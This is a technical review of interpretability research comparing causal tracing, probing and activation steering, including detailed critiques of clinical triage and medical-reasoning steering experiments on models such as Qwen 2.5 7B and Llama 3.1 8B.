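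Across 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, tracing did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Layer choice explained less of the variation in these tests, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

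They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing identifies where a fact passes through the model during normal use, which may not be the best place to change it.

### Later tests of location

Newer studies suggest that tracing is somewhat useful for choosing a layer for a whole model, but not for an individual fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) searched for the best layer for each fact in three models with up to 12 billion parameters. Using one fixed layer for every fact usually worked almost as well. For GPT-2 XL on the dataset that Hase and colleagues used, the fixed layer scored 98.7%, compared with 100% for the best layer per fact. The best fixed layer varied much more between models than between datasets.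 Tracing chose better layers than random selection, but a faster method based on gradients beat it in 11 of 12 comparisons on GPT-2 XL, by about 2% on average.

Tracing can place the same fact at different layers depending on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16 for "is in the middle of" and to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". These are isolated examples, but they illustrate why one trace is a poor guide to where to make a permanent edit.

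Across a whole model, the layers that tracing identifies can still roughly match those where edits work best. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. In their two main models, tracing identified early-to-middle layers, and edits worked best in an overlapping but not identical range. They therefore chose where to edit by trying different layers.

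Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that researchers can be misled when they argue in the opposite direction and take a successful edit as evidence of where a property is stored. Wang and Veitch used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention blocks) in a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding difference-of-means directions at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same at random heads worked much less well. But when they used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to training across all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective when edited alone, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

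The first comparison was biased because the probes and the steering directions came from the same hidden states. A head with a weak truth signal gets a noisy direction, so steering there fails even if a better edit exists. The trained edits are also limited, because training can create a new way of producing truthful answers instead of using one the model already had.

These experiments could not be checked against a fact's true location, because nobody knew it. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by choosing the location themselves. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They split these people into groups and let training on each group's details change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, picked separately for that group. They then applied methods meant to make a model forget and checked which weights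 these methods changed.

None of the three existing methods targeted the right weights. The best had an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance, for distinguishing weights that held the details from weights that did not. Even so, in the 1-billion-parameter model it suppressed email addresses almost as well as a simple method that was given the correct weights. Further training on other people's details then brought back more of the addresses suppressed by the existing method than of those suppressed by the simple one. For numerical details, such as phone numbers, the two methods were equally resistant to this retraining.

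This limits what we can conclude from Hase and colleagues' result. Changing an answer doesn't require finding where the old one is stored, but removing the old one so that it stays removed may require it. The evidence is limited, because the method that was given the correct weights also used a different training objective, and ordinary training may spread a fact much more widely than this experiment did. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which combined tracing with direct tests of the weights in models that process images and text, also found that choosing the right layers mattered for forgetting one person's identity without disturbing other knowledge.

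### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

"The model represents this property" can mean several things, and Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, separate three of them:

- A property is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new examples of the same kind as the training data.
- It is strongly decodable if the probe's prediction also changes correctly when researchers alter the part of the input that determines the property.
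- It is steerable if changing the hidden state along the probe's direction makes the model act as though the input had changed.

For steering, they use a close relative of the projection formula. Projection sets the probe's reading to zero, while this version moves it from its current value *s* to a chosen value *s*\*:

*h*′ = *h* + [(*s*\* − *s*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

They applied these tests to π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They probed for task progress, defined as the share of time remaining. In simulation, a probe on an early layer predicted it with an *R*² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). But when they changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", the prediction hardly changed. Progress was weakly decodable, but this probe had probably learned to predict it from the images alone.

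Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a probe on a later layer, using examples with swapped instructions, which they labelled as showing no progress. This probe responded correctly to swaps, though its *R*² on ordinary examples fell to 0.33. They count this as strong decodability. However, they tested the probe on the same kind of change they had trained it on, so it may only have learned to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene.

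In all ten trials with a swapped instruction, the robot still reached for the original object. So the first probe, which missed the change, matched the robot's behaviour better than the second, which detected it.

Shifting the early layer's progress reading by 0.2 failed to steer the robot. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not come close to those from the corresponding later moment. The experiment tested only one direction at one layer and one strength. The probe on that layer had also failed the instruction test, so the result doesn't show that a strongly decodable signal can't steer the robot.

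### Steering where the answer is not decodable

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found more cases where steering worked but the answer was not decodable than cases where the answer was decodable but steering failed. Nadaf had expected to find the second kind. The study covers 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each steering vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts with and without worked examples. Nadaf called a task steerable if adding the vector gave more than 10% accuracy, and decodable if the logit lens ranked the right token in its top ten more than 10% of the time at some layer.

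Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both steerable and decodable, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only decodable and 1 was neither. In one case, steering the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens found it at most 5.6% of the time in the unsteered model.

The scoring probably explains part of that gap. A steered answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, but the lens was scored only on the next token. Even in steered runs, the lens found the capital at most 7.8% of the time at any layer, including the last, where it gives the model's own output scores. Because the model names the capital 88% of the time, it must usually generate something else first or start the name with a token that the lens did not count.

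The logit lens is also a weaker detector than a trained probe. A small neural network trained on the hidden states recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. Three of the other five involved the colours of objects, and the test is uninformative for these because there are so few colours that a control network trained on shuffled labels did as well as the real one. In the remaining two cases, first letters in the base Llama model and synonyms in the instruction-trained Mistral model, steering worked but no decoder found the answer.

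Steering can work in these cases because a steering vector does not have to contain the answer. Nadaf's vectors worked best in early layers, and passing them through the output layer gave mostly unrelated tokens. They seem to act like an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out using facts stored in the weights. Steering can therefore trigger a computation whose result a probe cannot yet find in the hidden states.

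## Clinical triage: four correction methods tested on the same errors

Nadaf's vectors steered models through simple tasks such as naming a capital. In March 2026, Basu and colleagues published a test of four methods for correcting more serious errors, in which a model read a message about a patient and failed to recommend urgent action. They tried all four on the same 400 messages. A probe detected the hazards almost perfectly, but each method either corrected no more than a minority of the missed hazards or broke more correct answers than it fixed. They concluded that changing a model's hidden states while it runs may have fundamental limits as a way to correct errors.

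### The messages and the two models

A physician invented 200 of the 400 messages, and 132 of these describe a hazard in one of 18 categories, including anaphylaxis, overdoses, missed prescriptions and privacy concerns. The other 200 are real, de-identified messages from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 describe a hazard. Three physicians independently labelled whether each message described a hazard, how severe it was and what the right response would be, then settled disagreements by consensus.

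The prompt described the model as a triage assistant and the message as one shared by a care coordinator. The instructions were to identify any hazard that required action and recommend what to do. The models replied in free text. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911", "call your doctor" or "same day", and counted the hazard as detected if it found one.

The two models were Qwen 2.5 7B and Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model from Guide Labs. Steerling's computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, each with an activation between 0 and 1 that a user can inspect and overwrite. Before any intervention, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards and raised 40 false alarms on the 256 harmless messages. Steerling detected 51 hazards and raised 78 false alarms.

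### How each method worked

Basu and colleagues tested concept steering on Steerling. For each message, they selected the 20 concepts whose average activation differed most between the hazards Steerling had caught and those it had missed, leaving the message itself out of the averages. They held these concepts at a fixed value, from 0 to 1, throughout the run. In other versions, they set each concept to its average among caught hazards or to its 95th percentile. As a control, they held randomly chosen concepts fixed.

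They attribute the failure to the concepts having little influence on the output. Nearly all activations (99.92%) were below 0.01. The selected concepts averaged 0.053 on caught hazards and 0.051 on missed ones, so the intervention had almost no difference to restore.

The other three methods used Qwen. For SAE steering, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from layer 14, in the middle of the network. They found 3,695 features whose activation differed between hazards and harmless messages, and chose the 20 most strongly associated with hazards. As the model ran, they set those 20 to their average level on hazards the model had caught, or to twice that level. No answer's classification changed. The researchers suggest that the residual stream carried the original information past layer 14 and that later layers compensated for the change.

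For the third method, the researchers first applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt to see how highly the model ranked six words, including "911", "emergency" and "ambulance". The words never ranked near the top. At the final layer, their average rank out of 152,064 tokens was 13,380 on caught hazards and 16,370 on missed ones. The researchers intervened at layer 22 because the words' ranks on caught and missed hazards differed most there relative to their spread. There they took the difference-of-means direction from missed hazards to caught ones, scaled it to length 1 to get a vector *v*, and added α*v* to the hidden state at the last token. They conclude that the model processes hazards in a distributed form that does not appear as particular words, and that *v* captures only part of it.

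The low ranks may have a simpler explanation. The last token of the prompt determines the first token of the reply, and a reply of up to 300 tokens does not have to start with "911" or "ambulance", even if it recommends one of them later.

For the fourth method, they trained a linear probe at every layer to recognise hazards, using hidden states averaged over all the tokens of the input. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982. They then computed a "truthfulness separator vector" at that layer, in the same way as *v*, and added it to the hidden state. The third and fourth methods are therefore the same method applied at neighbouring layers.

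Basu and colleagues used the probe only to choose the layer, although its direction distinguished hazards from harmless messages almost perfectly. They steered with the separator vector, which points from missed hazards to caught ones and had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the probe's hazard direction (1 would mean the same direction). The vector separated caught from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814, which they take as a sign that the model "knows that it knows" and still fails to act. However, they describe held-out data for the probes but not for this vector, and a direction fitted to 144 examples in 3,584 dimensions will separate those examples better than new ones.

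### Corrections and disruptions

The table shows the results on hazards only. Concept steering is scored on the 132 physician-written hazards, and the other methods on all 144.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections disrupted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: selected concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: selected concepts at their 95th percentile | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
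| Steerling: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: hazard features in the SAE, both strengths | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random features in the SAE | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer 22 vector, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer 23 vector, strength 5 | not given | not given | +10 |
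| Qwen: layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The layer 23 vector did best, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 at strength 10, but it left 60 of the 79 original misses uncorrected. Basu and colleagues say this may be because the model's behaviour depends on several independent factors that no single direction can capture. In their explanations, they do not consider whether the vector's direction affects the output scores.

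They argue that regulators should demand evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that a transparent architecture is enough. They apply this argument to the European Union's duties for high-risk systems, which now start on December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

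### Half of the misses depend on the parser

The program that scored the replies missed many recommendations. Its list of phrases included "call doctor" and "contact your provider" but not "contact doctor", which the prompt gave as an example of an action. The prompt also named a care coordinator as the reader, so Qwen often wrote about the patient in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program also missed.

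When Basu and colleagues improved the parser, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, or from 65 detected hazards to 105. Under the improved parser, at least 40 of the original 79 misses therefore counted as detections. Steerling's sensitivity rose less, from 35.4% to 43.1%, with seven more false alarms.

The paper treats this as a problem only for the size of the gap, because the same parser scored the replies with and without steering. But the researchers also used the parser to sort hazards into caught and missed when they computed the steering vectors. If half of the "missed" group had recommended action in other words, the vectors partly represent a difference in phrasing. Some corrections may also be only changes in phrasing, such as from "the patient's provider" to "your provider". The paper does not give steering results under the better parser.

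Scoring free text is hard even with more careful methods. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six frontier models 60 vignettes from another triage study and had two language models grade the free-text replies. On the four clear emergencies, the models appeared to recommend too little urgency in 50% of free-text replies, but in only 21% of replies when they had to answer the same messages with a single letter. All the free-text errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the graders had to place on a scale that offered "within 24 to 48 hours" or "emergency department now". Basu and colleagues chose free text because an earlier version of this work had found that forced-choice answers could make models look worse. The newer results show that free text can also make them look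 worse.

### The 53-point gap on other scales

Scoring both sides by AUROC already cut the headline gap from 53 points to 33. The better parser, or a comparison of accuracies, also makes the gap smaller:

| What is compared | Probe | Qwen's replies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC and sensitivity, original parser | 98.2 | 45.1 | 53.1 |
| AUROC and sensitivity, better parser | 98.2 | 72.9 | 25.3 |
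| AUROC for both, original parser | 98.2 | 64.8 | 33.4 |
| Accuracy for both, original parser | 96.3 | 70.3 | 26.0 |

Measuring both sides by AUROC and using the better parser would leave a gap of about 20 points, or more if that parser added false alarms.

The probe also learned from labelled examples, which Qwen did not have. The physicians' idea of a hazard is broad. Of the 132 hazards they wrote, 37 fall under prescription adherence or the two privacy categories, and a sensible reply to a privacy concern may not tell anyone to call a doctor. The probe could learn that such messages count as hazards, but Qwen had to infer it from the words "any clinical hazard requiring action". Broad labels do not explain all the errors, however, because Steerling also missed all four paediatric overdoses and all three neurological emergencies.

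### Could the probe be detecting the source of the message?

Hazards make up 66% of the physician-written messages but only 6% of the real ones. A probe that could tell the two sources apart would therefore appear to recognise hazards, even if it detected nothing medical. The paper does not calculate how well such a probe would do, but its counts are enough to work it out. Suppose a classifier labels every physician-written message a hazard and every real message harmless:

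- Its sensitivity is 132/144, or 91.7%.
- Its specificity is 188/256, or 73.4%.
- Its AUROC is the average of the two, or about 0.83.

This classifier has an accuracy of 80%, ten points better than Qwen's replies.

The obvious check is to score the probe separately on each source. Basu and colleagues break down the models' replies by source, but their appendix gives the probe's scores only for all 400 messages together. Even so, the pooled score sets a minimum for each source. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless message, and an AUROC of 0.9816 means that the probe put about 678 of them in the wrong order. Of all the pairs, 8,976 consist of two physician-written messages. If every one of the 678 errors fell among those, the probe's AUROC on physician-written messages would still be 1 − 678/8,976, or about 0.92. (Averaging the score over the five rounds of cross-validation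 would change this slightly.)

The difference between the sources does not explain the gap, because within the physician-written set the probe still leads by at least 35 points under the original parser, slightly more than on the full set. The difference also inflated the AUROC of Qwen's replies, which is 0.65 on all the messages but 0.57 on the physician-written ones and 0.58 on the real ones.

The real messages provide much weaker evidence. Only 2,256 pairs consist of two real messages, so the same calculation guarantees an AUROC of just 0.70, and there are only 12 hazards to test on. One of the paper's proposals is to leave the model unchanged and use a probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. The weaker evidence matters for this proposal because the monitor would have to work on real messages.

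### A signal that is present from the first layer

The model's later processing barely improved the probe. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, the earliest tested, and ranged from 0.954 at layer 3 to 0.982 at the best layer. Hidden states at layer 0 contain little beyond the identity of each token, so averaging them over the whole input gives something close to a count of the words used. By the same calculation as before, the layer 0 probe must have an AUROC of at least 0.85 on the physician-written messages alone.

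A classifier trained directly on the text might therefore do nearly as well, but Basu and colleagues did not test one. Without that baseline, the probe's score shows only that the messages contain enough information to identify most hazards. It does not establish that Qwen had identified the hazard and then failed to act on it.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it reads. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on SAE features from three models to recognise emergencies in 60 triage vignettes. When the probes read features from across the whole vignette, their AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00. At the last token before the answer, it was 0.87 to 0.88 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.80 to 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.49 to 0.53 for Qwen3 8B, which is close to chance.

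Some of that drop may come from the SAE for Qwen3, which reproduces hidden states with about 34% error. The researchers also tested only one layer of that model. But if urgency can be decodable across the message and absent where the answer begins, a probe that averages over the whole input, like the one in Basu and colleagues' study, can overstate what information the model has available when it replies.

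### Why concept steering resembled a fresh draw

Setting Steerling's selected concepts to zero changed the classification of 42 of the 132 hazards, and doing the same to random concepts changed 55. This is strange because the concepts supposedly have little influence on the output, and the selected ones had an average activation of about 0.05 to begin with.

Random sampling would explain this. Basu and colleagues generated the original replies by sampling at a temperature of 1, drawing each token from the model's unmodified probabilities. They mention greedy decoding only for the two vector methods, so they probably sampled Steerling's steered replies too. With sampling, even a tiny change can lead to a different token, and the rest of the reply may then differ as well, even with the same random seed.

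If Steerling had simply answered again, with the same 47 in 132 chance of catching each hazard, it would have caught about 30 of the 85 it had missed and missed about 30 of the 47 it had caught. The random-concept control came close to this, catching 26 of the 85 and missing 29 of the 47. In another test, the researchers added racial or ethnic descriptors to the same vignettes, and the number of hazards caught rose from 47 to 59, 64 or 49, depending on the group. Changes of that size make it hard to detect a modest effect of steering with one reply per message. Still, the comparison shows that the selected concepts did no better than random ones, as the paper concludes.

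### What the SAE null result can support

The SAE was poorly suited to the task. It learned 16,384 features from the 62,662 tokens in the 400 messages, or fewer than four tokens per feature. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, so a feature was unlikely to represent one recognisable idea. Other SAEs, for the instruction-trained version of Qwen 2.5 7B, had been public since 2025. Their developers trained them on 500 million hidden states, with 64 features active at a time, and found that steering with single features at layer 15 plainly changed the model's replies. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that a better SAE might isolate hazards more effectively, but incorrectly state that none was available for Qwen 2.5 7B.

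Even a good SAE might have failed with this design. The researchers chose features that distinguish hazards from harmless messages, then set them to the level typical of caught hazards. But the probe's success implies that the model already represents missed hazards as hazards. If so, those features were already near the target level, and resetting them would have changed little. Features that mark a message as physician-written would have the same problem, since 70 of the 79 missed hazards were physician-written.

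It is still odd that the SAE procedure changed none of the 144 classifications, even with random features or doubled activations, because it replaced the hidden state with an approximate copy. Even at a strength of 1, the layer 22 and 23 vectors coincided with 10 to 12 changed answers. The paper does not report how far the SAE procedure moved the hidden states or whether it altered the wording of any reply, so the results can't rule out a software fault that left the model unchanged. Later layers may have compensated, but this is also untested, and they can't compensate for every change at a single layer, because the layer 23 vector had an effect.

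In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' experiment with an established SAE for Gemma 3 4B, removing features or steering along a related direction changed at most 2 of 60 answers. They had chosen those features for their connection with the multiple-choice format, so the experiment provides little evidence about features that represent urgency.

### The vectors were small, and their effect was still growing

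Each steering vector had a length of 1 before the researchers multiplied it by the strength, so a strength of 10 adds a vector of length 10. How large that is depends on the length of the hidden state it is added to. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports hidden-state lengths of about 244 to 391 at layers 22 to 24 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model for images and text with the same number of layers and width. If the hidden states in Qwen 2.5 7B have similar lengths, a strength of 1 adds a vector 0.3 to 0.4% as long as the hidden state, and a strength of 10 adds one 3 to 4% as long.

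Other researchers scale the vector to avoid this problem. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length, because a fixed number can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. It tests fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The smallest nonzero fraction, 0.1, would be more than twice the largest push that Basu and colleagues probably gave.

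This casts doubt on the results at strength 1, which the paper calls the standard strength. At that strength, the layer 22 vector, the layer 23 vector and the random vector each produced as many corrections as disruptions, between five and seven of each. The steered replies used greedy decoding, but the replies that defined the caught and missed groups were sampled, so the switch in decoding alone could have caused these changes. A count of the changes in greedy replies without steering would settle this, but the paper does not include one.

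At higher strengths, the vector clearly helped, and this is the most solid steering result in the study. The net gain at layer 23 rose from 0 at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10, while a random vector at strength 5 made the results worse by 6. There is no random control at strength 10 because the researchers ran out of their four-hour computing budget. But if corrections and disruptions were equally likely, a split as uneven as the 19 corrections and 4 disruptions at that strength would occur only about three times in a thousand.

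The experiment stopped while the gain was still increasing, so it does not establish the limit. A stronger intervention might have corrected more errors or made the replies incoherent. The result is also optimistic, because the researchers apparently computed the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on.

### More hazards caught, but at what cost in false alarms?

Catching more hazards is not necessarily an improvement in judgement, since a model that raises the alarm about everything catches them all. *FearCaut-Qwen*, which studies whether steering along a "fear" direction changes how a model rates earthquake damage to buildings, separates the two possibilities with a standard method from signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of hazards caught, *F* is the share of harmless cases flagged, and *z* converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve, then

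*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first number measures how well the model tells hazards from harmless cases, and the second measures how much evidence it needs before it flags a hazard. In the earthquake study, steering shifted this threshold.

Basu and colleagues count corrections and disruptions only among the hazards, and do not report how steering affected the 256 harmless messages. Before steering, Qwen caught 65 hazards and raised 40 false alarms, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.89. After steering, it caught 80 hazards. If false alarms rose to about 58, *d*′ stayed the same, and the best correction method in the study made Qwen flag more messages without making it better at telling hazards from harmless ones. If false alarms stayed at 40, *d*′ rose to about 1.15, and steering made the model better at triage.

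## Steering trials on medical reasoning and invented entities

In the clinical trial, the longest steering vector was probably only 3 to 4% as long as the hidden state, so stronger steering might have corrected more errors. Two studies from May and June 2026 used steering about five times as strong. Liu steered a model while it answered medical exam questions. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, steered one while it answered questions about places and people that do not exist. Liu's probe picked up only a weak signal, while Galeone and colleagues' probe made no mistakes. In both studies, steering along the directions that detect the problem left most of the errors uncorrected.

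### Errors on questions the model usually gets right

Liu had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each, reasoning step by step. A wrong answer counted as "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and the model had answered the question correctly in at least six of the ten attempts. More than 99% of wrong answers were that long, so the label effectively covers occasional errors on questions the model can usually answer, whether or not long reasoning caused them. These made up 31% of all wrong answers. Most of the rest involved a false medical fact or a break in the logic.

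A probe on the hidden state at the last token of the answer separated overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% achieved by labelling every wrong answer "not overthinking". The probe correctly classified 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking ones. Its balanced accuracy was 62.3% and its AUROC was 0.672. The paper's abstract reports the 71.6% figure as balanced accuracy, but its results section shows that it is ordinary accuracy.

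Under Liu's definition, all the long wrong answers to a question get the same label, so this probe sorts questions by whether the model usually gets them right. Liu argues that the signal arises while the model is answering, because a probe at the end of the question reached a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%. Liu compares this with 71.6%, but the matching figure is 62.3%, so the difference is about 8 points instead of 17. A finished answer may also contain more information about how hard the question was. A second probe, which separated overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy, is more relevant to correction.

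### Twenty-nine steering configurations

Liu tried five families of steering on Llama. Most used either the weights of a probe or vectors pointing from the average hidden state of wrong answers to that of correct ones. Others steered several layers at once, took the vectors from the end of the question, or combined several directions. In most cases Liu added the vector at layer 16. At the usual strength of 1.5, the added vector was about 17% as long as the hidden state. Liu tested 23 of the 29 configurations on all 1,273 test questions and the other six on 1,175.

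None of the 29 configurations raised accuracy significantly. The abstract describes the change as about zero, but the results ranged from a loss of 12.1 points to a gain of 1.8, and seven of the losses were individually significant. The table shows three of the configurations alongside other interventions on the same test. Where the paper gives only percentages, the counts are calculated from them.

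| Intervention | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector matched to the type of error | 142 | 144 | −0.2 |
| The same, taken from the end of the question | 155 | 135 | +1.6 |
| One vector shared by all types of error | 125 | 279 | −12.1 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | 131 | 177 | −3.6 |
| Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer | 133 | 208 | −5.9 |
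| Small learned network | 140 | 104 | +2.8 |

With the matched vector, 142 wrong answers became correct and 144 correct answers became wrong. Steering may not have caused all of these changes, because Liu sampled the answers at a low temperature, and the unsteered model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% across runs. Each steered run had its own baseline, but the paper does not report how many answers change between two unsteered runs, so we can't tell how many of the 142 corrections the vector caused.

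A result near zero can mean that an intervention does nothing or that the test was too small to detect its effect. Liu puts the power of each comparison at about 20%, so each would miss a real but modest effect about four times out of five. For the matched vector, Liu therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen margin. The data ruled out effects larger than 2.5 points, since the 90% confidence interval ran from −2.4 to +2.0. But two of six configurations that combined directions for particular types of error failed the test even with a wider margin of 3 points.

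Liu also argues that if steering really helped by 2.5 points or more, the chance of all 29 results falling near zero would be less than one in a quadrillion. This calculation assumes the tests were independent, but they used the same questions and many of the vectors were similar. The safer conclusion is that none of these methods produced a large gain.

Liu tested the code by steering the model towards refusing borderline requests. Refusals rose from 4 to at most 9 out of 50, and steering the other way changed little. A software fault is therefore unlikely, which Basu and colleagues could not say of their SAE experiment. The refusal test does not show that the medical vectors were strong enough or in the right place, because it steered at layers 26 to 28 and at strengths of up to 6.

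Steering selectively did not help either. On 300 questions, Liu applied a probe at every token and steered only when it predicted a low chance of a correct answer. Four versions of this method changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +2.7 points, none significantly. The probe was trained on the last tokens of finished answers and performed poorly on unfinished ones. It put the chance of success below 50% at 93% of tokens, so the method steered almost all the time.

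Nine configurations on Qwen2.5 7B changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. On 300 science and maths questions from another benchmark, the matched vector had no net effect on accuracy and the shared vector lowered it by 7 points.

### Is the error signal entangled with reasoning?

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs for reasoning, so pushing along it disturbs useful computation. To measure the overlap, Liu took a vector *v* from the average wrong answer to the average correct one for each of the three types of error, and averaged the three vectors to get a shared direction *s*. The specificity of each vector is the part of its squared length that does not lie along *s*:

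specificity = 1 − cos²(*v*, *s*)

This value is 0.119 for overthinking, so about 88% of the vector is shared, and the vector lies only about 20 degrees from *s*.

Liu interprets the shared part as computation relevant to the task, but the direction *s* captures only how right answers differ from wrong ones in general. Overthinking errors are wrong answers, so we should expect a large overlap. The average also includes the overthinking vector itself, which guarantees some overlap. Even three vectors at right angles to one another would each come out as one-third shared.

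Liu contrasts this with a refusal direction, which had a specificity of 0.999. The average did not include that direction, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would score about the same. When Liu included refusal in the average, the figures moved closer together, to 0.851 for refusal and 0.335 for overthinking.

Steering along the shared direction lowered the score by 12.1 points, which is more direct evidence that the direction matters. Part of the damage was a bias towards one answer option, which received up to about half of the answers in the runs where Liu examined the text. This bias shows that steering disturbed the model's answering, but not necessarily its medical reasoning.

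The entanglement account also doesn't easily explain why the matched vectors did no harm. If the shared direction accounts for 88% of a vector's squared length, the vector's component along that direction is 94% of its length. A push of 1.5 along the vector therefore moves the hidden state by 1.4 in the direction that supposedly did the damage. Yet accuracy stayed level at that strength and at twice that strength. The overlap alone doesn't account for the results, and the two procedures may have differed in some other way, such as how often they steered.

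The third piece of evidence is the 3.6-point drop in accuracy from erasing the overthinking direction. As a control, Liu removed ten random directions, one at a time, on 300 questions, and accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average. This control is lenient because hidden states usually vary little along a random direction, so removing one barely changes them. A version of the erasure that adjusted for how much the hidden states vary in each direction lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not significant. Liu calls the erasure method LEACE in the abstract but explains in a footnote that it is a simpler projection and that the full LEACE method remains untested.

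Liu allows for another explanation, that the direction is necessary for correct reasoning. It might, for example, track how settled the model's answer is. Erasing it would then remove information the model needs, and pushing along it would replace that information with a false value. Under both explanations, erasure should do harm and a fixed push should not help. They differ on whether there is a separate error signal that a more precise intervention could target.

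### What did raise accuracy

Of the changes to the hidden states, only a correction from a small nonlinear network significantly improved accuracy. The network reads the hidden state at layer 16, compresses its 4,096 numbers to 64, and adds a correction that can differ from one hidden state to the next. Liu trained it to move overthinking states towards the average correct state while leaving correct ones nearly unchanged. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), with 140 corrections and 104 disruptions. This gain was small given that the network halved the distance to the average correct state. It was also smaller than the 3.4-point spread between unsteered runs, so the experiment needs repeating.

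Methods that left the hidden states alone did better:

| Method | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Answers generated per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small learned network | 69.7% | +2.8 | 1 |
| Probe chooses among ten answers | 70.7% | +5.3 | 10 |
| Majority vote over ten answers | 72.7% | +7.4 | 10 |
| Abstaining on the least promising 40% of questions | 72.3% of those answered | +5.5 | 1 |

Majority voting corrects overthinking errors almost by definition, since most of the model's answers to those questions were right. But voting also improved accuracy across the whole test set, and it needs no access to the model's internals. With three answers per question, choosing by probe was slightly more accurate than voting (70.6% against 69.2%), but the difference could be chance. With ten, voting was more accurate. At least one of the ten answers was correct for 94.2% of questions, so both methods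 often chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

Abstention makes the answers a user sees more accurate overall, but it does not correct any wrong answers. At 60% coverage, the figures imply that the system answered 764 questions and got 552 right. It withheld 509 answers, of which about 211 were wrong and 298 were right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

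The probe used for abstention was also weak. Its AUROC fell from 0.716 on held-out training answers to 0.610 on the test set. It beat five simple measures, the best of which used the uncertainty of the output probabilities and reached 0.569. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.635, but that prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Agreement among ten answers gave 0.804.

### Correctness directions in other models

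Llama is hard to study exhaustively because each test of a steering vector requires generating long answers again. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training a model with 3 million parameters to solve number puzzles. The model combines six given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, writing down each step and marking when it goes back to try another route. A program can work out exactly whether the target is still reachable after each step, so labelling the steps does not depend on human judgement.

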